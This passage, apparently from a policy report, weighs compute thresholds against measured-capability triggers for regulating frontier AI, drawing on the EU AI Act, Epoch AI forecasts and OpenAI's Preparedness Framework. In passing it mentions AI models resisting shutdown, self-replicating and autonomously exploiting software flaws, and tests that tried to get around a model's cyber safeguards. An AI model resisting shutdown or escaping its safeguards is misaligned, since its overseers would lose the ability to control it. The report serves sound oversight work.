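Heim and Koessler also value compute because outsiders can check it, for instance by asking the company that rented out the chips. Erben and colleagues, who studied in 2025 how this would work in practice, were less confident. Cloud companies hold records from which an official could estimate the size of a training run, but it is unclear whether the EU AI Act gives anyone the right to see them. Detecting a run that a developer has not declared is harder still. They suggest protecting whistleblowers, keeping a register of large computing clusters, and investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared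 compute. Such investigations would also flag a company that had declared its compute honestly but found a more efficient method. Erben and colleagues expect comprehensive checking to remain difficult without new laws or international agreements.

A developer under an affirmative safety burden would already have to submit a file of evidence, so a regulator could ask for the inputs to both formulas to be included. Erben and colleagues similarly recommend that EU notifications include the number and type of chips, the duration, the expected utilisation and the basic design of the model. If the two methods gave very different totals, the regulator would know to ask questions, although this only helps with developers who submit a file.

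Under Heim and Koessler's scheme, when a model crosses the threshold, the regulator learns that it exists and the company has to spend money on understanding the model's risks. The scheme would also allow protective measures at this stage, provided the company could drop them if they turned out to be unnecessary.

### Hooker's objections and the replies

Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, published the best-known critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, in 2024. Cohere's policy paper from the same year summarises it, arguing that thresholds in medicine and aviation, such as the one for low birth weight, work well because the measured quantity has a direct and well-evidenced relationship to the harm. It says the relationship between training compute and harm is indirect and changes with the technology.

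Part of the objection is that capability depends on more than compute. Developers can also improve a model by removing duplicates from its training data, by fine-tuning it, or by giving it tools and reference material. More compute occasionally makes a model worse at a particular task. Cohere cites smaller models that outperform larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

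That comparison exaggerates the problem because it measures size rather than compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. By the parameter method, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon 180B about 3.8 × 10^24, so Falcon used roughly five times the compute, though it is about twenty times larger. The smaller model still outperformed it, which supports Hooker's argument, but a regulator who counted compute would have been misled much less than one who counted parameters.

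Risk also depends on much besides capability, including the training data, the safety work and the setting in which people use the model, and a compute total measures none of these. Cohere adds that experts disagree on how to count the operations, so a threshold such as 10^25 looks more exact than it is. The Commission has since answered many of the counting questions, at least for the EU, but its 30% margin shows that the total is still an estimate.

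Cohere argued in a July 2024 paper that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, so regulators might overlook immediate risks. This complaint became outdated that same month, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant difficulties but misdescribes the laws. Both the EU AI Act and the 2023 US order used compute mainly as a first filter, and a rough proxy is enough for that. Hooker's objections are strongest against a law that would decide from compute alone whether a developer may release a model, and Heim and Koessler also oppose such a law. Cohere's list of options for policymakers includes thresholds that change over time and complementary measures.

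Heim and Koessler still disagree with Cohere about whether a compute threshold will miss too many dangerous models. Heim and Koessler accept that some models below the threshold will be dangerous and expect other rules to deal with part of the problem. Cohere expects more and more models far below a threshold to outperform models above it. If that happens, regulators who rely on a threshold would examine the wrong models.

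Evidence since 2024 partly supports Hooker but does not settle the matter. Erben and colleagues, who favour thresholds, concede that pre-training compute is now less closely related to capability. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute predict text better. Compute also weakly predicts average results over many tests, but it does not reliably predict the result on any single task. This is a problem for safety law because many of the abilities that worry regulators, such as finding software vulnerabilities, involve specific tasks.

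For example, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Fine-tuning on good synthetic data later raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68%, using only about 2% of the model's original training compute. Erben and colleagues add that small models improved this way seem less flexible than large ones across different kinds of problem. They conclude that broad ability still requires a good deal of pre-training, and that compute remains the best proxy available before release.

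The Commission has taken a similar position. It calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities but the most suitable option at present, and says it may take test results into account in future.

Gupta and Reddie think the deeper problem is that US policymakers never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, and the compute proxy gradually became the goal. The 2023 order mentioned biological weapons and cyberattacks, but its reporting duties depended on the amount of compute used in training. When officials later withdrew the export rules, they talked about burdens on industry and relations with other countries but hardly mentioned misuse. The withdrawal is weaker evidence than the paper suggests, since a new administration might also have withdrawn rules based on capability tests. Still, a statute should name the harm so that people can later check whether the threshold still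 tracks it.

Developers may also arrange their work to stay below a threshold.

### Computation after training

The largest omission from a count of training compute is inference compute, which rises when a model reasons for longer or tries a problem many times and keeps the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the EU threshold, the 2023 US order and the UK's emerging voluntary code, and finds that none bases a duty on inference compute.

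A rough calculation shows why a training threshold cannot capture the difference. Using a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because the parameters stay fixed. For DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, this comes to 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token.

| Way of using the model | Tokens generated | Inference compute | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short answer | 500 | 3.7 × 10^13 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
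| One long chain of reasoning | 50,000 | 3.7 × 10^15 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| A hundred long attempts at the same problem | 5 million | 3.7 × 10^17 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The last user spends ten thousand times as much computation as the first and may solve problems that the first cannot. But the hundred attempts take only about a nine-millionth of the computation used in training. Adding them to the training total would barely change it, so raising or lowering the threshold would not capture this difference either.

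A developer has to include inference in the EU count in one case, when a model generates private data for its own further training. The same operations performed for a customer do not count.

Ansari observes that companies build software around a model to give it memory and tools, and that much of the resulting ability lies in that software. Engineers have also learned to compress capable models until they run on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can observe their use. Ansari concludes that training compute no longer determines capability in the most advanced systems. This is probably true if "determines" means that nothing else matters. But it is compatible with Erben and colleagues' finding that large-scale training provides the ability on which later techniques build. Ansari too would keep training thresholds as a preliminary screen.

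A threshold for inference compute would be hard to write. A training run is one large project with an identifiable owner, whereas inference consists of enormous numbers of small requests, many of them sent by other programs. Ansari points out that monitoring these requests would also reveal what individual people ask. Developers do not know during training how much compute their customers will later use on each problem, so under such a threshold they could not tell early whether the law covers them. A regulator could close part of the gap by testing models with as much inference compute as users can realistically afford.

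### Post-training and learning from other models

Counting all the compute used in post-training would still miss most of its effect on performance. The techniques that Heim and Koessler reviewed can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while adding only a few per cent to the compute used. At the lower end of this range, a model trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, would perform like an unimproved model trained with about 1.7 × 10^25, which is above it. However, these multipliers come from particular tasks, and most developers now use post-training, so it distorts comparisons between current models less than these multipliers would imply.

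A "student" model can also learn from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, a technique called distillation. The student needs much less compute than the teacher did because it can learn from the teacher's good answers. The Commission does not count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. If training the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and training the student takes 10^24, the student's total is 10^24 plus the compute used to generate any private training data. That total is well below the EU threshold, regardless of what the student has learned.

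Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would be worse in most cases. Every small model that learned from a large one would inherit the large one's total, so a program that sorts customer emails might become a covered system because of its teacher. Text written by AI models is also spread across the public internet, and no developer could trace all of it back to its source. The exclusion is a reasonable counting rule, but it makes the total a better measure of the compute used to train a model than of the knowledge the model gained from other models.

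### Small specialised models

Some systems can do serious harm with very little training compute because they perform one job. Gupta and Reddie describe models that the Ukrainian military runs on modest hardware. These models have only millions of parameters, making them about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. Another example is a data set of Chinese origin for training software to find radar and missile components on naval destroyers. Such systems fall far below every compute threshold in force.

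These examples weigh more against using compute to control weapons than against using it to select general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler never proposed using a compute threshold to find every dangerous program, and the EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, whatever their size. But the objection also applies to civilian fields, where a narrow model for designing proteins could raise serious concerns at a scale unremarkable for a chatbot.

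The 2023 US order dealt with this by setting a lower threshold for biological models. This approach requires lawmakers to know in advance which fields are dangerous, and to set and maintain a threshold for each. Lowering the general threshold instead would bring in very many harmless models. The Commission's calculations show that a threshold of 10^23 FLOP already covers a language model with 600 million parameters. That threshold would still be far too high to cover the smallest military systems that Gupta and Reddie describe.

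## Why a fixed compute threshold goes out of date

The largest training runs grow every year, so more and more ordinary models pass a fixed compute threshold. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less compute, so a dangerous ability that once required a run above the threshold can later come from a run below it. A single threshold can therefore cover too many ordinary models and miss dangerous ones at the same time, and moving it to correct one problem makes the other worse.

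### Growth in training runs

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to *Trends in AI*, a collection of statistics from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. At fivefold a year, the largest runs grow tenfold in about 17 months, so a threshold set at the compute of the largest run would be only a tenth of the new largest run's compute by then.

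GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, using an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is fifty times the EU threshold and five times the threshold in California and New York.

A fixed threshold also becomes easier for companies behind the frontier to reach as chips get cheaper. Epoch AI calculates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If the whole cost of a $50 million training run at the threshold fell accordingly, the same run would cost about $15 million three years later.

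### How many models pass the thresholds

Epoch AI's list of publicly disclosed models, which runs to about mid-2025, includes 33 that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, the EU threshold. It includes 22 more that probably took less but might have passed the threshold. Developers announced roughly two models above the threshold each month during 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. If that pace had continued, the total would have passed 60 by October 2026. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold.

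Far fewer models had passed 10^26. Only two on the list have estimates that high: Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though the Claude Opus 4 estimate is speculative. Grok 4 would be a third.

These counts are rough because many developers don't publish the inputs. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and gives no figure for another eight. For some models, it estimates training compute from test scores. When Epoch AI checked this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly putting it above the EU threshold.

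Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 forecast falls to 61 if investment stalls and rises to 528 if AI proves very profitable for many companies.

The forecast covers only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited or set a record on a test, so it omits many smaller ones. When the institute made its forecast, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable. The forecast also counts several versions built on one main training run as a single model, so a law that treated each version separately would cover more models.

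### How efficiency lowers the compute a dangerous ability needs

Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took a certain amount of compute to train, and that the compute needed to reach it falls by a factor of *g* every year. Then:

**Compute needed after t years = starting compute ÷ g^t**

If the ability first needs 10^26 FLOP, the time before it can appear in a model below 10^25 depends heavily on *g*:

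| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Years until the ability needs less than 10^25 FLOP | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The lowest and highest rates come from *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The paper reports that published estimates range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The two middle rates show how quickly the answer changes within that range.

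The last column assumes that the gains continue at the same rate, which is hard to believe at the top of the range. A single Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed could perform 4.6 × 10^20 operations in about two weeks. A sixtyfold rate may describe how quickly developers caught up with one level of ability, but it is a poor basis for a three-year forecast. If progress did go that far, compute thresholds would no longer be workable. Barnett makes the same point about a dangerous model that someone could train on one consumer chip.

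Models near the EU threshold already show a large gap between compute and ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, to place the models on one scale of capability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale, Grok 4 scores 2.51, and o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, scores 2.47 at its highest reasoning setting. The best models gain about 0.55 points a year, so o4-mini is less than a month behind Grok 4.

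Epoch AI thinks o4-mini probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, given its small size. If so, a regulator who relied only on the EU threshold would examine GPT-4, a much weaker model from 2023, but miss o4-mini. The comparison isn't a clean measure of training efficiency, since o4-mini uses extra inference compute to reason and may have learned from larger models. It also reflects general performance rather than danger.

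### Why estimates of efficiency differ so much

Researchers don't observe efficiency directly, so they usually estimate how much a model should have improved from its extra compute and attribute the rest of the improvement to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that extra labour and machinery cannot explain. The efficiency estimate can therefore include the effects of anything left out of the calculation, such as better training data.

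Another approach is to measure how much less compute later models needed to match a level of ability that an earlier model had reached. This catch-up rate can be faster because later developers can copy published methods and train on the earlier model's answers. It is more useful when a dangerous ability already exists and a regulator is worried about how soon smaller developers will have it, but less useful for predicting how far better methods will push the most advanced models.

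Ho and colleagues used their capability scale to estimate efficiency gains, and found rates that were higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. They acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better on a programming benchmark than expected from their position on the scale, and worse on one that uses images. A rate based on average performance could therefore be quite wrong for a specific dangerous ability.

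The formula also assumes that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites evidence that most past improvements worked best at large scale. In the extreme case it uses as an illustration, capability equals training compute multiplied by the quality of the methods, but can never exceed the square of the compute.

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that a dangerous ability requires a capability of 100, and that no training run below 10 units of compute can reach it. A developer needs 100 units of compute with methods of quality 1, and 10 units with methods of quality 10. Raising the quality to 50 doesn't reduce the compute needed any further. In this extreme case, a regulator could lower the threshold once and leave it there.

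Real progress probably falls between this case and the simple formula. The paper adds that developers who could not use more compute might invent methods better suited to small runs. An affirmative safety burden would give them a reason to do this, since a model below the threshold would not need a safety case. Efficiency just below the threshold could then improve faster than past rates suggest.

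### Raising the threshold or lowering it

A lawmaker who wants to cover the most advanced models of the day has to keep raising the threshold. If the aim is to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold has to keep falling. Starting both at 10^26 FLOP shows how quickly they separate:

| Years later | Threshold that follows the frontier (growth of 5 a year) | Threshold that follows a fixed danger (g = 3) | Threshold that follows a fixed danger (g = 6) |
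|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After two years, the thresholds for the two aims differ by a factor of 225 even at the slowest rate of efficiency improvement, so no single threshold between them would serve both aims well.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a fixed level of ability becomes harder as efficiency improves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that Erben and colleagues would raise the EU threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. The AI Act allows updates, but Ansari notes that it contains no formula for making them automatically.

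Barnett considers an international ban on training above a set amount of compute, and concludes that governments would have to lower the limit if developers became able to train catastrophically dangerous models below it. He also proposes restricting research that makes AI more capable, to slow the efficiency gains that let developers do more with less compute. Governments might then have to keep track of researchers and interview them regularly, which is far more intrusive than lowering the limit. Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would probably be necessary to hold back AI for more than a few months.

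An affirmative safety burden is meant to cover dangerous systems, which is a reason to lower the threshold as dangerous abilities come to need less compute. At *g* = 6, an ability that first needed 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^23 after just under four years. But in 2025 there were already about ten times as many known models above 10^23 as above 10^25, and most of them were probably harmless. Requiring a safety case for every model above 10^23 would cause the overload and wasted expense of over-inclusion.

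Raising the threshold keeps the number of safety cases manageable but leaves dangerous capabilities uncovered as they spread to more developers. If a model needed a safety case one year, an equally capable model built two years later might not, and its developer might be a smaller company with weaker safeguards.

A regulator would usually have some warning of this, because the same improvement that helps small developers also helps large ones. If better methods make training three times as efficient, a developer using 10^25 FLOP gets the performance that used to take 3 × 10^25, and one using 5 × 10^26 gets what would have taken 1.5 × 10^27, more than any known training run. New dangerous abilities are therefore likely to appear first in the largest models and reach smaller ones later.

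The delay gives the regulator time to write rules for the smaller models. If an ability first needed 10^26 FLOP and the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the regulator would have about two years at *g* = 3 but only about seven months at *g* = 60. It could use that time only if the leading developers tested for the ability and reported what they found.

### Effective compute

One proposed remedy is to count effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in efficiency:

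**Effective compute = actual training compute × g^t**

Here *t* is the number of years since a chosen base year. California's SB 1047 had a criterion based on a similar idea, which compared new models with those of 2024, until legislators dropped it.

If *g* is the same for every developer, this is equivalent to dividing the ordinary threshold by *g* each year. It deals with dangerous abilities that take less compute to train over time, but it also brings harmless models into scope faster than a fixed threshold would.

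Using effective compute also makes coverage depend on *g*, a rate that researchers disagree about. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP two years after the base year, and the law covers models above 10^26 in effective compute. At *g* = 3, the total is 4.5 × 10^25 and the model is exempt. At *g* = 6, it is 1.8 × 10^26 and the developer has to produce a safety case. The total varies by a factor of 400 between the lowest and highest published rates, compared with the EU's 30% margin for actual compute.

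A common rate would also misjudge individual companies. It would credit a developer using old methods with improvements it had never adopted. It would also underestimate the capability of a developer whose unpublished method was far better than its competitors', which is the developer a regulator would most want to find.

A regulator could instead measure each model's efficiency from its test results. Epoch AI's method of inferring compute from test scores comes close to this by estimating how much compute other efficient models would have needed to score as well. DeepSeek-V2 took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train but scored like a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24. A regulator could treat the larger figure as the model's effective compute.

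But some of the difference is error rather than efficiency, and it is hard to tell how much. The institute doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, since their extra inference compute may change how training relates to test scores. Because this way of measuring effective compute tests capabilities and expresses the result in FLOP, it also requires a finished model, and so loses the early warning that made training compute attractive.

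### Thresholds relative to the largest training run

A law could also cover every model trained with, say, at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. The threshold would then rise automatically as training runs grew, and the number of covered models would stay much smaller. Epoch AI's three scenarios for 2030 show the difference:

| Scenario | Total models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | Models in 2030 with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute |
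|---|---|---|
| Investment stalls | 61 | 3 |
| Past trends continue | 235 | 11 |
| AI is very profitable for many companies | 528 | 56 |

The middle column is a running total and the last column counts a single year, so the two are not directly comparable. The figures in the last column are also inputs to the forecast, not results. The middle figure there extends a historical growth rate of 11% a year, and Epoch AI describes the trend behind the stalled scenario as weak. Still, a specialised regulator might manage 11 models a year, which is close to the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues want to cover.

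With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Of the 25 models with numerical estimates on the mid-2025 list, only six reach it. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B would all fall below it, although they are above the EU's current threshold.

The rule depends on knowing the size of the largest training run, which its developer may not have published. Even estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. With that much uncertainty, the threshold could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26. A regulator could require developers to report their largest runs, but Ansari points out that no jurisdiction he examined has an independent technical way to verify such figures.

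Ranking models avoids setting a ratio, but someone still has to choose how many to include. Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that was in the top five by training compute when it was released, while an earlier version of its database used the top ten. Under an affirmative safety burden, the same change would let developers release models ranked sixth to tenth without first showing that they were safe.

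Developers would also find a moving threshold harder to plan around. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a threshold tied to them rises by a factor of 3.3 over nine months. A model trained with twice the threshold compute could fall below it before release, just because a competitor had trained something larger. The developer could escape the burden by waiting. A law could prevent this by using the threshold in force when training began, and by keeping a model covered until the regulator exempted it.

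Neither change would stop a later developer from training an equally dangerous model without a safety case once the threshold had risen. A relative threshold therefore suits a regulator concerned mainly with abilities that might first appear in the newest models. To cover abilities already known to be dangerous, the regulator would need a trigger that doesn't weaken whenever someone trains a larger model.

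## Measured capabilities as a trigger

A capability threshold covers a model because of what it can do. A dangerous model still crosses the threshold if its developer finds a cheaper way to train it, and the threshold doesn't move when a competitor trains something larger. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by AI companies, calls the tests behind such thresholds frontier capability assessments. They test whether a model has abilities that could increase risks to public safety and security, for example by helping someone develop biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks.

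In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had published policies with capability thresholds, but that regulators had not yet used such thresholds. Most experience with this trigger therefore comes from companies applying their own rules.

### From a harm to a decision

Applying a capability threshold takes six steps. The examples come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

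1. The rule-maker names a harm. OpenAI's policy concerns harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
2. The rule-maker states the ability that would make the harm more likely, such as giving someone with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.
3. Testers choose tasks that stand in for this ability, because nobody can test it by making the weapon.
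4. The testers draw out the model's best performance, for instance by giving it tools and many attempts.
5. They compare the results with the level that the rule-maker set in advance.
6. Somebody decides, usually on incomplete evidence, whether the model has reached that level.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to get around its cyber safeguards. A tester who left the refusals in place would mostly be measuring the safeguards. A trigger should depend on what the model can do without them, since the safety case is the place to judge whether they are good enough.

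Step 5 requires a capability threshold, and Koessler and colleagues explain how to derive one. A risk threshold states how much risk is acceptable, while a capability threshold states what a model may be able to do before its developer needs extra safety measures. They would start with the risk threshold, trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high. Compute would be used only to select the models that need this attention.

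Suppose a government will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a deadly biological attack succeeds only because of a model, and expects 20 groups to attempt an attack (these numbers are invented). If all 20 can use the model, it may raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 20,000. If safeguards prevent 18 of them from using it, the limit rises to 1 in 2,000. The government would then set the capability threshold at the level that would raise a group's chance of success by that limit.

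Nobody can measure such a small change, and the number of groups is a guess, so Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not to determine them. The calculation is still useful because it includes likelihood. In 2024, they found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and gave less weight to how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict if attackers have no access to the model or society has improved its defences. Thresholds set without risk estimates may also unintentionally allow far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons, or the reverse.

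### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's framework has two levels in each of three fields:

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a threat without human help when connected to equipment |
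| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Outperforms people as a research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months |

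At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing the model. At the Critical level, it must also have them during development. The April 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

The fixed baselines keep the levels from changing over time. If OpenAI compared each new model with the tools available the year before, each would seem to add little, because novices would already have the previous year's models. With a 2021 baseline, all the help AI has added since then counts.

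One measure in the self-improvement level is weaker because it can be confirmed only after research has run five times faster for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and a law that relied on it would impose the burden only after months of the acceleration it was meant to control.

OpenAI tracks an ability at these levels only if somebody can measure it. It puts several other worrying abilities, such as replicating and resisting shutdown without human help, into a separate group for further research. This approach is sensible for a company deciding what to test, but a statute that copied it would leave a model uncovered if nobody yet knew how to measure its most dangerous ability.

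### The first Critical model

OpenAI applied the Critical level for the first time in 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that Astra's early test results were strong enough that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold.

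The evidence came from three kinds of test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop attacks from known security flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the test's material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. It found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

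OpenAI still had to judge the evidence as a whole, because the Critical level refers to "many" well-protected critical systems, while the expert assessments it described concerned one browser and one operating system. That works when a company is deciding cautiously against its own commercial interest, but a developer trying to avoid a statute with the same wording could dispute the meaning of "many" for months.

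### The "cannot rule out" rule

A law could cover a model only after someone has shown that it has the dangerous ability. OpenAI's August announcement suggests a different rule, which covers a model unless its developer can show that it lacks the ability. An affirmative safety burden already requires the developer to prove that a covered system is safe, and a "cannot rule out" rule adds the burden of proving that a system is not covered.

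The difference matters most when the evidence is limited. Suppose a law covers any model that can complete at least 20% of attacks of a certain kind, and a model completes 6 of 50 test attacks, or 12%. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 24%. A regulator who had to prove that the model's true success rate was at least 20% would fail, so the model would be exempt. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the model would be covered because its true success rate could be as high as 24%.

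If the developer ran 200 test attacks and the model completed 24, the rate would still be 12%, but the interval would shrink to about 8% to 17%, which would let the developer rule out 20%. This kind of rule gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, whereas a rule that requires proof of danger rewards minimal testing. The interval accounts only for chance, so running more attacks does not correct for unsuitable tasks or for testers' failure to draw out the model's best performance.

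The two rules also need different tests. Tests meant to show that a model has an ability should be as hard as a real attack, while those meant to show that it lacks one should be easier, like the proxy tasks in a safety case based on inability. ExploitBench uses known flaws, so a perfect score could not establish that Astra can find unknown ones, but the score left little basis for ruling out that ability. A regulator should approve the tests in advance, because a developer could otherwise claim to have ruled out an ability by choosing tasks that almost any model would fail.

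The rule would cover far too much if it applied to every model, since nobody can rule out an ability in an untested model. Lawmakers would need a simple first filter, such as training compute, to decide which developers have to test at all. They would also have to decide what applies while it is unclear whether a model has the ability. In Astra's case this period lasted 25 days, and OpenAI used it to tighten security, monitor the model's work and pause some activities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute required. But a developer can reverse such measures if later tests are reassuring, so they are easier to justify on weak evidence than a full safety case.

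### General ability compared with the best models

Some rules apply based on a model's general ability rather than a specific danger. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which *Recital 111* defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it has such capabilities.

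Lawyers disagree about whether high-impact capabilities are enough for a model to be covered. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the model must also pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it, which involves a significant effect on the EU market that can spread at scale. The recital supports the opposite view, since it treats a model with high-impact capabilities as presenting systemic risk. Requiring both would bring back the circularity problem, because a developer could accept its test scores and still dispute coverage by arguing that the model was not dangerous.

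The Act does not specify which tests to use. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest combining several benchmarks into one score. Their study is one of six that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, released in October 2025 to inform how the EU applies the Act. Using results from more than 30 models, they calculated a weight for each benchmark:

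| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Very hard expert-level questions | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Difficult mathematics problems | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

The formula multiplies each result, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, by its weight, adds the four products and subtracts 5.25. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of results that best separates the models. Hobbhahn and colleagues treat this combination as a measure of general capability.

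The threshold is the score of a reference model that the regulator considers just capable enough to include. If that model were OpenAI's GPT-4o, the threshold would be 0.99. A hypothetical model with 70% on MMLU-Pro, 45% on GPQA-diamond, 50% on MATH-level-5 and 85% on HumanEval would score 0.87 and be exempt. Another four percentage points on GPQA-diamond would raise its score to 1.01, just over the threshold.

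Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing models in stages, so that developers of weak models don't have to pay for every test. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing. The next stage would use GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cutoffs of 40% and 45%. Only models that passed these stages would take the remaining tests, including more expensive ones in which the model works as a software engineer. The percentages are only illustrations, but a capability trigger designed this way could spare small developers most of the expense.

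A general score can miss a model that is dangerous in one field. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a model trained on biological data, meets many of the criteria the Act associates with systemic risk. It also finds the Act's definition of a general-purpose model ambiguous for biological models. None of the four benchmarks in the formula would show how well ESM3 designs proteins. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that its own definition of frontier AI has this problem, and suggests using one threshold for general ability and others for specific risks, where meeting any one would be enough.

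### When progress speeds up or stalls

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The Forum uses this definition for its membership, not as a proposed law. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes anything within a year of the state of the art, which it measures on a broad set of benchmarks.

The two definitions cover the same models while progress is steady but can cover different ones when it isn't. Suppose a leading developer's model scores 100 on some general measure, a follower's scores 95, and the best models have been gaining 10 points a year. The table shows which developers' new models would be covered two years later if both developers released them immediately.

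| What happens over two years | Leader's score | Follower's score | Best score a year earlier | Forum definition | *Frontier AI Auditing* definition | Fixed threshold of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain 10 points a year | 120 | 115 | 110 | Both | Both | Both |
| The leader gains 30 points a year, the follower 10 | 160 | 115 | 130 | Leader only | Leader only | Both |
| Progress stops at 100 and the follower catches up | 100 | 100 | 100 | Neither | Both | Both |

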